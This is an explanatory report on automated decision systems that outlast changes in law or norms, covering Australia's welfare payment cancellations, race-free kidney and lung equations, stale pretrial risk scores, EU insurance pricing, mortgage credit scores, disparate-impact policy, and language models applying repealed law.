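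A second, wider compensation process began in October 2026 and addresses several of these criticisms. Invitations are being sent in batches. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, the department will tell people what each cancellation was for and when it happened, and let them claim additional losses in the same application. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost income support, and claims for other financial losses of up to $250 need little evidence.

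But people still have to apply, and an invitation does not guarantee payment. DEWR will consider psychiatric injury, but not stress or humiliation unconnected to a personal injury, so the scheme remains narrower than the Ombudsman wanted. The process covers cancellations for refusing or leaving work and for missing a reconnection deadline. DEWR's list of eligible decisions does not include the 985 persistent-failure cancellations, which DEWR had already reviewed under the first process.

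### The separate dispute over section 42AM

A much larger dispute concerns the reconnection deadline. When a job seeker's payment is suspended over a missed task, the person must meet a specified requirement to restore it. Section 42AM allows the payment to be cancelled if they have not done so within four weeks of being told the requirement. The computer counted the four weeks from its notice of the missed task, which made the deadline about two days too short. DEWR discovered the error in September 2024 and paused the cancellations that month. It is inviting claims over decisions going back to December 2020.

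In September 2025 a Guardian headline, citing a new analysis, put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites that article in a footnote as evidence of concern about section 42AM, but confines the main findings on unlawful cancellation to section 42AF(2). On DEWR's account, the reconnection error under section 42AM was a program miscounting a period that the law had already fixed, so finding it did not require noticing a new rule. The figure of 300,000 therefore does not measure how many people lost money because the software was not updated for the 2022 amendment.

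### What has resumed

On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted two parts of the framework: cancellations for missing the reconnection deadline and suspensions for refusing work. It expects the rest to resume in early 2027. Its current Secretary, Duggan (2026), said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that section 42AF(2) would stay paused until the necessary safeguards for human decision-making were in place. The department told the Ombudsman in 2025 that it was manually holding back cancellations under that section. If the section resumes in early 2027, officers will begin applying the discretion almost five years after Parliament created it.

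The repair is taking this long partly because it requires more than changing the code. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officers will consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling anyone's payment. They need to know about those circumstances to do this, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that providers keep better records and pass them on. An officer with only the generic notes that the Ombudsman's staff saw could approve a cancellation with little more information about the person than the computer had.

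The two agencies have also written a joint protocol, which Duggan lists among the responses to the Ombudsman's recommendations. It sets out who does what, and who must consult whom, when legislation changes. This addresses the mistake of April 2021 fairly directly, but the protocol's value will depend on whether staff follow up questions like the one Services Australia asked about "must". The Digital Protections Framework is still a draft. Public consultation on it closed in September 2026, more than four years after the Act required the Secretary to issue it, and DEWR is considering the responses.

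## What happened when medicine removed race from its formulas?

In 2021, American kidney specialists publicly and deliberately removed race from their main formula. They made this change themselves, whereas the Australian officials who cancelled payments unlawfully had overlooked a change in the law. Laboratories could switch by replacing one short equation with another, but results from the old equation had already helped set thousands of people's places on the transplant waiting list. The new equation did not help those people until the body that runs the list ordered hospitals to go back through their records.

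### How race entered the equation

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a body of standard size. Measuring it directly is impractical in everyday care, so laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail, and use it to calculate an estimate called eGFR.

*A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2009) presented a formula for this that guidelines later recommended. Its developers, a research group called CKD-EPI, pooled ten studies that had measured GFR directly in 8,254 people, and fitted an equation to the results. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is

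eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^(age) × 1.159 if he is Black

The last factor raises the estimate by 15.9% because Black participants in the pooled data had a GFR that much higher, on average, than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. An older equation raised the estimate by 21.2%.

The developers used age, sex and race as proxies for factors besides kidney function that affect creatinine, chiefly muscle mass. A muscular person can have a high creatinine level and healthy kidneys. The developers had incomplete data on muscle mass, whereas any clinic could record age, sex and race. They advised caution with patients who had unusually high or low muscle mass, but the race factor was the same for every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass.

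### Why a task force rejected the factor

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the use of race. Medical students and trainee doctors had led the call for change, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021).

One objection to using race was that filtration is a biological function and race is a social category, as Healio's *After NKF/ASN task force report, CMS takes on equity issues* (2021) explains. Sorting patients into "Black" and "non-Black" also ignores the diversity within each group. The other objection was that the factor, by making a Black patient's kidneys look healthier, could delay diagnosis and referral for a transplant. Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, said referral was the biggest concern of those who wanted race removed.

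*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) had examined that concern in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Because the race factor raises eGFR, these patients reached an eGFR below 20, a key threshold for transplant referral and listing, sooner without it. The study also found that the common estimates corresponded poorly with directly measured kidney function, so it was hard to defend the later date as the medically correct one.

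*A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the task force considered 26 ways of estimating GFR and compared five of them closely on six criteria. These included agreement with measured GFR, the consequences for care, and whether laboratories could readily adopt the method. The members agreed unanimously that the formula should not include race.

This was largely a change in norms. In 2009 the developers included race because it improved the estimate. By 2021 an equation that used race could be unacceptable for that reason, even if it estimated GFR well.

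### Three results from one blood test

Laboratories could have deleted the 1.159 and left everything else alone, as some institutions already had. The task force instead recommended an equation that the CKD-EPI group had refitted to the same data without race, which changed the other numbers too. For the same man it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.68, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 20.9 with the race factor and 18.0 without it. The 2021 equation gives 19.2.

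In the United States, an adult on the kidney transplant list starts to accrue waiting time once eGFR is 20 or lower, or from the start of regular dialysis if that came first. This man's blood test qualifies him under either of the other equations, but not under the one with the race factor.

Suppose his eGFR without the race factor falls by 2 units a year. With the factor, he reaches 20 only when the figure without it has dropped to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3, which happens about 1.4 years after that figure passes 20. Under the 2021 equation, he qualifies between seven and eight months after it passes 20. The race factor therefore delays him by about nine months compared with the 2021 equation.

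The refit also affects patients to whom the race factor never applied. For a white man of the same age with the same blood test result, the estimate rises from 18.0 to 19.2. If his kidneys decline at the same speed, he starts to accrue waiting time seven or eight months later than under the old formula.

### What the change did to accuracy

The CKD-EPI group tested the equations on 4,050 people from 12 studies, most of whom had better kidney function than the man in the example. The table shows the median error in each group. The equation in the last row also uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function.

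| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

With creatinine alone, the refit equation underestimated GFR for Black participants by about as much as the old one had overestimated it, and introduced an overestimate for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 units to 7.6. However, only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the table is weak evidence about errors near the transplant threshold.

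In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) objects to the change. He argues that the original formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults will lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new formula. The CKD-EPI group projected a smaller fall, of about 3.1 million, and an increase of about 600,000 among Black adults. Either figure for the fall will include some people who were wrongly diagnosed and others whose disease doctors will now miss. A missed diagnosis can expose a patient to drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys, while an estimate of kidney function that is too low can keep a patient from drugs that would help.

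The objection is sound for creatinine. The task force thought the refitted equation's performance acceptable, and its possible consequences did not fall disproportionately on any one group. For all the creatinine equations in the table, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of measured GFR. The task force also wanted doctors to use cystatin C much more, especially to confirm results in patients with or at risk of kidney disease. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites research that found no association between race and the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. Clinics can therefore leave race out with little or no loss of accuracy if they pay for the cystatin C test as well. If they rely on creatinine alone, they have to accept a larger error for one group or the other.

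In Europe, by contrast, the laboratories' professional federation still supports the 2009 equation but without separate values for Black patients, because Black people are a smaller share of the population there, according to *CYSTATIN C*. This avoids the new overestimate for the majority, but Black patients get the equation with the race factor deleted, the version with the largest error in the American data.

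### Correcting the waiting list

From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules of the US transplant system, banned formulas that included race. Hospitals' transplant programmes could use any formula without a race variable (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), so two programmes could follow the rule and still give the same patient eligibility dates months apart.

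*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients who were already on the list. The list stores the date each candidate's waiting time began, and a longer wait can give a candidate higher priority. A man whose blood test gave 20.9 in 2019 would still have had a late starting date in August 2022, even though his programme could no longer use race to calculate eGFR. An organisation can correct a system's logic and still use the old logic's results because they are stored as data.

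In December 2022 the OPTN's board voted unanimously to backdate the waiting time of affected candidates, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. This was a look-back review, a re-examination of past decisions to find and correct the wrong ones. People can dispute whether a new standard justifies reopening old decisions, but these decisions were still affecting who would be offered the next kidney.

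Each programme had a year to search its list, notify its candidates and request a correction for everyone eligible, and had to attest by 3 January 2024 that it had finished. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* offered programmes a data file of current candidates recorded as Black, with details of how each had qualified for waiting time. The network could compile this file only because it still recorded race. Without those records, programmes would have struggled to find the people whom the formula had disadvantaged.

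Because institutions had to search for the affected patients, a kidney patient did not have to know that the formula had changed. Under Australia's second compensation process, by contrast, people who lost benefits have to apply.

Howell's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (2023) shows that only 12 of 232 programmes had attested halfway through the year, although the programmes had together completed 6,103 corrections. The median correction added 1.7 years of waiting time, and the largest added 16.4. By then, 506 of the candidates with corrected waiting times had received a kidney.

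### Whether backdating led to more transplants

In March 2026, Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covering 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black (HealthDay, 2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received corrections that added a total of 51,061 years of waiting time. The median gain was again 1.7 years, which is substantial given that the wait for a kidney averages three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

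The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares transplant rates after a policy begins with their earlier level and trend to test whether they jumped or changed direction. The policy's start was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among all other candidates, the change was 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the decline does not look like an effect of the corrections.

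The policy was not assigned at random, so something else in early 2023 could have contributed to the jump. The data start in January 2022, which leaves only a year to establish the earlier trend, and the ban on race-inclusive formulas came in the middle of that year. Two results still make the corrections a likely cause. Non-Black candidates at the same hospitals showed no clear jump in the same months. Among Black candidates, transplants from deceased donors increased, but there was no significant change in transplants from living donors, according to ConsultantLive. This pattern fits the corrections because waiting time helps determine who gets a deceased donor's kidney, while a living donor usually gives to a particular person.

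If the number of kidney transplants had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for 31.1% of candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the rest. The study did not find such a loss. One likely reason is that the number of transplants rose. Howell counted 24,435 in the year before the July 2022 ban and 26,835 in the year after it. An unchanged average doesn't rule out that some candidates waited longer because others had moved ahead of them, but it suggests that the correction did not greatly harm other candidates as a group.

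### Patients whom the search did not reach

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one transplant centre were eligible for a correction, but only 109 received one. Of the others, 26 had left the list, 26 had already had a transplant and nine had died. The remaining 104, almost half of the 213 who could still have benefited, did not receive a correction because they lacked the laboratory records that the policy required.

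The missing records were old blood tests. A programme had to show that a patient's eGFR had once been above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or lower without it, which for many patients had happened years earlier. The patients who got no time back were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken during dialysis. Howell found that 61% of Black patients who joined the list in the year before the ban had qualified through dialysis. Someone who first saw a kidney specialist when their kidneys had nearly failed may never have had the earlier test, so the remedy probably worked least well for people who had received the least care.

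Nationally, programmes corrected 32% of Black candidates' listings in the year after the mandate, according to an analysis by the researcher Schold, as described by CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. The other 68% includes people the factor had never delayed, so it doesn't measure how many patients were missed. But centres seem to have applied the policy unevenly. Boston Medical Center, where some of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* authors work, lists variation between transplant centres among the problems still to address.

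The search also covered only people on the list, so a patient whose doctor saw a reassuring eGFR in 2015 and never referred them had no waiting time to correct. A nephrologist quoted by ConsultantLive says getting onto the list "remains the challenge".

### Lung function

Lung specialists made a similar change in 2023. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and its software compares the result with a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The widely used equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also included race. They predicted smaller volumes for Black people than for white people, because that was the average difference between healthy people in the reference data. Critics argued that poverty, pollution and other harms might explain part of the difference, in which case the software was treating the damage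 from them as normal.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended that laboratories predict normal lung function with a single race-neutral equation, which averages across the groups in the reference data. This change raises the predicted value for most Black patients, so the same test result looks worse than before, and lowers it for most white patients, whose results look better.

Removing race from the equations that predict lung function can change how much money a person receives. Suppose a Black veteran breathes out 2.25 litres in the first second, and the race-specific equation predicts 3.0 litres for him while the race-neutral equation predicts 3.3. His result is 75% of the first prediction and 68% of the second. For common lung diseases, the US rating schedule for veterans gives a 10% disability rating to results of 71% to 80% and a 30% rating to results of 56% to 70%. Switching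 to the race-neutral equation would therefore raise his rating from 10% to 30% and increase his compensation.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Diao and colleagues projected that the race-neutral equations could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing, or how severely. Impairment without obstructed airways would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $500 million for white veterans. These are projections of what would happen if everyone switched and no thresholds changed.

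A lower result can also harm a patient. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether someone can survive the removal of part of a lung, and some employers use it to decide who is fit for jobs such as firefighting. Under the new equation, a Black patient could qualify for compensation but lose the chance of an operation. The Thoracic Society acknowledged the risk of harm and called for a wider review of how doctors, employers and insurers use the tests. Diao and colleagues found that the race-neutral equation predicted symptoms, new disease and death about as well as the old one. This finding does not settle where the cut-offs for surgery or jobs should be, since doctors and employers set the existing ones with the old percentages in mind.

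It is hard to establish how many clinics have switched. The Society's recommendation is not binding, although a US rule on discrimination through clinical decision tools gives hospitals a reason to review their equations. Each laboratory selects an equation in its own software, and an older device may need an update before it offers the race-neutral one. Transplant programmes had to attest that they had searched their lists, but the Society cannot require a similar attestation from lung laboratories. During the transition, a patient who visits two clinics can therefore get different results even if they breathe equally well in both tests, and a doctor who compares this year's percentage with an older one has to check which equation produced each.

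## What happens to risk scores when the rules around them change?

Laboratories replaced the kidney equation because doctors no longer accepted one of its terms. A risk score can become outdated even if everyone still accepts all its terms, because a reform can change how often people miss court hearings or fail to repay loans. Most of the evidence comes from American criminal courts.

### Bail scores after bail reform

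Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. Many poor defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay bail. In the 2010s many states and counties began giving judges a risk score, hoping that judges would release more low-risk people without payment. The score adds up points for facts such as age, past arrests and missed hearings. A separate table converts the total into a recommendation, such as release, supervision or detention.

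Koepke and Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that these scores make "zombie predictions". Developers fit the scores to records from the old bail system. Virginia's original tool used cases from 1998 and 1999, and Ohio's used cases from 2006 and 2007. But the reform that introduces a score often also introduces reminders and support services that help people return to court, so the score estimates how likely defendants are to turn up without that help.

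Reminders can considerably reduce missed court hearings. In a New York City experiment that Koepke and Robinson cite, simple text messages reduced them by 21%, and messages with more information by 26%. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of defendants whom a caller reached came to court, compared with 73% of those the caller could not reach. The Colorado comparison is weaker evidence, since people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway.

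Suppose a county labels 1,000 defendants "high risk" and another 1,000 "low risk". In the old records, 400 of the high-risk group and 100 of the low-risk group missed a hearing. The county decides that an ankle monitor is justified for any group in which more than 30% miss hearings, so its table recommends monitors for the high-risk group. The county then starts sending reminders, and the numbers fall to 240 and 60. The high-risk group's rate is now 24%, below the 30% threshold, but its members still have the same points and label, so the table still recommends monitors for all 1,000.

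The usual way of validating a score could easily miss this. Researchers calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example it only falls from 0.70 to 0.68, because the high-risk group is still four times as likely to miss a hearing. The AUC measures how well a score ranks people, but the county's limit concerns how many of them actually miss hearings. Finding the problem requires comparing the predicted rate with the current one, which statisticians call checking calibration.

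Koepke and Robinson made this comparison for Colorado's tool, which came out in October 2012, seven months before the state's bail reform became law. The table shows what happened to defendants in the tool's highest risk category.

| Highest risk category | Projected | Denver, 2013 | Denver, 2014 | Mesa County, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a hearing | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Charged with a new offence | 42% | 18% | 20% | 28% |

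These gaps are large, but the reform probably explains only part of them. Some of the 2013 cases must predate the law, and Denver's rates were slightly lower that year than in 2014. Denver had already put 22% of its defendants in the highest category in 2012, when the developers had expected 8%, so the category may have included many people who were less risky than those in the original data. People in Mesa County's lowest category did slightly worse than projected.

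The figures for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a national tool developed from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, are also mixed. In the places that tested it, 30% of people with the highest score for missing court missed it, compared with a projected 40%. Among people with the highest score for new crimes, the rate was 52%, close to the projected 55%. The 2018 draft of *Danger Ahead* predicted that old data "will lead to" overestimates of risk. In a later abstract, Koepke and Robinson wrote only that it "may cause" them, which fits the evidence better.

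### Two generations in Chicago

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues tested what happens when a model trained on one generation assesses the next. Their data covered 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s.

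The models were well calibrated for the older group. For the younger group, a simple model using factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty overpredicted arrest by 89%. Actual arrests rose by only about 0.53 percentage points for each point of predicted risk, so young people with a predicted 40% chance of arrest had an actual chance of about 21%. A model with 35 characteristics still overpredicted arrest by 56%.

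Courts rely heavily on criminal records, so the researchers also added arrests at age 17 or 18 to the models and predicted arrests from ages 19 to 24. This reduced the overprediction to about 67% for the simple model and 35% for the larger one. Both models overpredicted arrest within every racial group examined, so racial bias cannot explain the whole error.

Lowering everyone's risk by the same proportion would not have fixed the models, because the risk factors had changed. Having a single caregiver barely predicted whether a child in the older group would later be arrested, but it was a strong predictor in the younger group. Family poverty was a better predictor in the older group than in the younger one. When models trained on each generation ranked the younger group, on average only 53% of the people one model put in the riskiest quarter were also in the other's riskiest quarter. The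 odds correction for a changed base rate would have left these ranking errors in place, because it assumes that the differences between people stay the same.

It is less clear how much of this came from changes in rules. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. Sampson, one of the study's authors, wrote in Vital City in February 2026 that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, but the study's results were almost identical when the researchers left drug arrests out. The study is therefore good evidence that predictions become outdated as society and policing change, but only indirect evidence about bail reform.

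The participants were also ordinary residents, and the models were built for research. Montana and colleagues want similar tests on people already in the justice system. Arrest trends have since levelled off or reversed in many places. An old model could instead underestimate risk where arrests are rising.

### Cook County's violence flag

Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015. In September 2017 its chief judge ordered judges to use the least restrictive conditions that would bring defendants back to court and keep others safe. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* examined court data on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Besides giving scores, the PSA flags people it rates as especially likely to commit violence. Among those released, about 1% of flagged people were charged with a new violent crime, compared with about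 0.5% of people not flagged.

The score for new crimes of any kind was also too high. Of the people with the highest score, 24% were charged with a new offence, whereas 55% of people with that score had been rearrested in the data used to build the tool.

These figures fit the zombie argument, but two other explanations are also possible. The developers built the PSA with data from other places, so it may have overestimated risk in Cook County from the start. The figures also include only people whom judges released. More than half of those rated high risk stayed in jail until their cases ended, and if judges kept the most dangerous ones, those released would be less dangerous than the high-risk group as a whole.

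New Jersey released 96% of defendants and reported that 14% of its highest-risk group were rearrested for violence, as one would expect if detention hides much of the risk. But Kentucky released a smaller share of defendants than Cook County (69% against 84%) and still had a higher rate of violence among flagged people, at 3%. Differences in policing or in how courts count violent crime probably matter too.

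The rules changed again on 18 September 2023, when Illinois abolished cash bail under the Pretrial Fairness Act. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), a campaign group, says Cook County still uses the PSA. Its volunteers watched hearings there and reported that 30.5% of defendants had a low score, and that judges ordered detention or electronic monitoring for 80.4% of them. A court spokesperson, quoted in WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026), objected that the law sets no quota for detention or release, and that judges were using their discretion to address specific risks.

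The campaign group's figures probably come from an unusual set of cases, because Illinois holds a detention hearing only if prosecutors ask for one. Still, an outdated overestimate of risk cannot explain why judges restrict people with low risk scores, so recalibrating the PSA would do little for them.

### Which scores courts have revised or dropped

Colorado revised its tool. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project*, tested the original on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016 and found an AUC of 0.58, only a little better than chance. They recommended a new version that dropped questions about phones and housing and added missed hearings as a factor. In a pilot, the new version had an AUC of 0.65. In its highest category, 34% of people missed a hearing and 26% had a new arrest, whereas the old tool projected 49% and 42%. The comparison is rough because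 the new categories group people differently. The civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado still objected, saying in *Dangerous, Misleading and Biased* (2020) that the revised tool took the state in the wrong direction.

New Mexico has expanded its use of the PSA, which now covers 12 of its 13 judicial districts. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) checked 10,872 felony cases from two districts and recommended that the state keep using the tool. Among people with the highest score for missing court, 51.5% missed it, compared with 40% in the data used to build the tool. Among those with the highest score for new crimes, about 40% committed one, compared with 55% in the original data. In these districts, the tool therefore seems to underestimate the risk of missing court and overestimate the risk of new crimes. Its predictions of violence were weaker.

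A recent validation can also rest on old cases. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) used arrests from January 2016 to January 2020. Illinois had ended cash bail two years before it appeared. The study can show how well the PSA worked under the old rules, but judges in McLean County now need to know how well it works without cash bail.

Some former supporters gave up on the scores. Philadelphia's district attorney and chief public defender stopped supporting a local tool in 2019, partly because they considered its data "stale", according to The Appeal. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk scores nationally, said the scores could no longer be part of its reform work, according to The Intercept. New York City instead replaced its tool in 2020, after using it unchanged for 17 years.

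### Recalibration and the judges' own memories

Defenders of risk scores can reply that a court can fix an old score. It can record how often people at each score miss hearings, then replace the old percentages or move the limits in its table. Koepke and Robinson say they have no general objection to prediction if someone tracks the outcomes and updates the model. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, told The Appeal that each jurisdiction can consider local conditions when deciding what to do at each risk level.

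Many courts lack the data to recalibrate risk scores. DeMichele, who led a study of the PSA in Kentucky, favoured regular recalibration but doubted that many judges or prosecutors knew how often defendants in their courts missed hearings. Courts also see outcomes only for people whom judges released, so if an old score keeps a group in jail, the court never learns that the group's risk has fallen.

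Recalibrating a risk score does not settle which facts it should count. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, ask whether a score should include past convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime. Such a conviction might still predict a new arrest. A statistician could accurately measure how well it does so, but someone else has to decide whether that is a reason to keep a person in jail.

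A fair comparison must also include judges, because their impressions of risk come from past cases too. In the months after Kentucky made risk scores mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to pay bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson, the legal scholar who measured this, told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Montana and colleagues say judges may overestimate the risk of younger generations for the same reason the researchers' models did, but nobody has measured whether judges adapt faster than models.

 

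### Insurance prices after Test-Achats

A 2004 European Union directive banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exception. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it had no end date and so could defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The exception ended for new contracts on 21 December 2012.

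The statistics were as accurate as before. Young women still had fewer serious car accidents than young men, and women still lived longer than men. As with race in the kidney formula, the objection was to using a fact even though it improved the prediction.

Insurers could not just delete sex from their formulas, because premiums still had to cover claims. Suppose young men cost an insurer €1,200 a year on average and young women €800. If 60% of its young customers are men, a single price has to be at least €1,040. If some women then leave because that price is poor value for them, and men become 70% of the group, the price has to rise to €1,080. The insurer therefore needs to know the mix of men and women even though it cannot charge them differently. The European Commission's guidelines allowed insurers to keep collecting this information for internal purposes.

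The guidelines also let insurers use other genuine risk factors that differ between the sexes, such as the size of a car's engine. A man and a woman who give identical answers must get the same price, but average prices for men and women can still differ. In Britain, the comparison site Confused.com reported in early 2017 that men were paying roughly £100 a year more than women for car insurance, up from less than £30 when the ban began.

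That doesn't show that insurers evaded the ban, since men may on average drive more powerful cars or make more expensive claims. Other changes also affected British premiums at the time, including a 2013 ban on referral fees in injury claims. The ruling's own effect is clearer between customers who differ only in sex. A young woman lost her discount for being female, and a man buying an annuity (a guaranteed income for life) lost the higher payments men had received because they die younger.

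Existing contracts could keep their sex-based prices, so a life insurance policy from 2010 could lawfully go on charging a man more than a woman for decades. An insurer that also sold new contracts needed its old formula for the existing ones and a new formula for the rest.

### The old score in American mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under US government control, buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders. For about two decades they required lenders to supply a Classic FICO score, whose versions date from roughly 1998 to 2004. Other lenders moved to newer scores, but mortgage lenders had little choice if they wanted to sell their loans.

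Mortgage rules changed considerably in that time. Since January 2014, for example, federal rules have generally required lenders to check that a borrower can afford the loan. A borrower with a score of 680 may therefore be less likely to default than someone with the same score in 2005, when lenders often made loans without proof of income. Such a shift matters less here than it would in a bail court, because a credit score mainly ranks borrowers. Lenders can re-estimate the default rate at each score without changing the score itself, and they observe repayments on every loan they make.

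Many people also came to think that unpaid medical bills reflect illness more than reliability, and newer scores give them less weight. The mortgage score kept its old formula, but some people's scores changed because the three national credit bureaus removed paid medical debts and those under $500 from their reports in 2022 and 2023. A federal rule of January 2025 would have removed the remaining medical debts, but a court in Texas struck it down that July.

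Replacing the score has been slow. A 2018 law required the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to create a process for approving alternatives. In 2022 it approved two, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which are based partly on how a person's balances have changed over time and can include rent payments if they are in the credit report. The agency planned to require both scores from late 2025, but dropped that date. In July 2025 its director announced that lenders could choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the old score, Classic FICO.

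The delay arises because investors, mortgage insurers and the two companies all use the score to set prices, and each has to learn what a given number means under a new model. A 700 under one model may not indicate the same risk as a 700 under another. Meanwhile, Fannie Mae reduced its dependence on any single score in November 2025 by dropping the minimum of 620 from its automated underwriting system, which makes its own assessment of the borrower.

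### When the government reverses its policy

American policy on disparate impact has recently reversed. Under this doctrine, a lender or employer may have to justify a neutral rule that harms one group more than another, even if it never intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in 1971, Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Court accepted it for housing in 2015.

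Developers built systems to satisfy the four-fifths guideline. Under this federal guideline from 1978, officials generally treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a vendor in 2023 has two screening models that predict job performance about equally well. The first passes 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The second passes 38% and 32%, a ratio of 0.84. The vendor chooses the second because it meets the guideline.

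In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, with the aim of eliminating it as far as possible. In hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff that September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In lending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its equal-credit rules.

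An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact under the 1991 law, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A state attorney general may therefore question a national employer or lender about disparities that a federal agency no longer asks about.

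The vendor's 2023 model is out of date in one sense because it reflects a test that the federal agency has largely stopped enforcing. It may also carry a new legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not throw out a promotion exam's results because of their racial pattern, unless it had strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. If Congress or the courts abolished that liability, employers would lose this justification. It is unclear how far the ruling would cover a choice between two models made before anyone applies, since that differs from discarding the results of an exam people have already taken.

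Returning to the first model could expose the employer to private lawsuits and state enforcement now, and to federal enforcement if a later government restores the earlier policy. Which policy is morally better is a separate question. To decide what to change, the employer would need to know why the vendor chose the second model, and the model's weights do not record the reason.

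## Do language models apply law that has been repealed or amended?

Yes, language models can apply a repealed statute to events that happened after the change. They can also make the opposite mistake and apply the new statute to events that happened before it. That answer sounds current, but it is usually wrong because courts generally judge past events by the law in force at the time.

Lawyers already use language models for research. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 558 Bavarian lawyers in which respondents named legal research most often as a use of AI.

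### Why a model picks the wrong version

Training data can contain more old text than new, just as training labels can contain more old decisions than new ones. Prior and colleagues cite research in which models often gave outdated answers to medical questions because older literature filled their training data.

The law can also change after a model's training cutoff. Until the end of 2024, German tenants who objected to the termination of their lease had to do so in a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model whose training data end in November 2024 will probably still apply the old rule, unless its training data already covered the amendment or someone gives it the new text.

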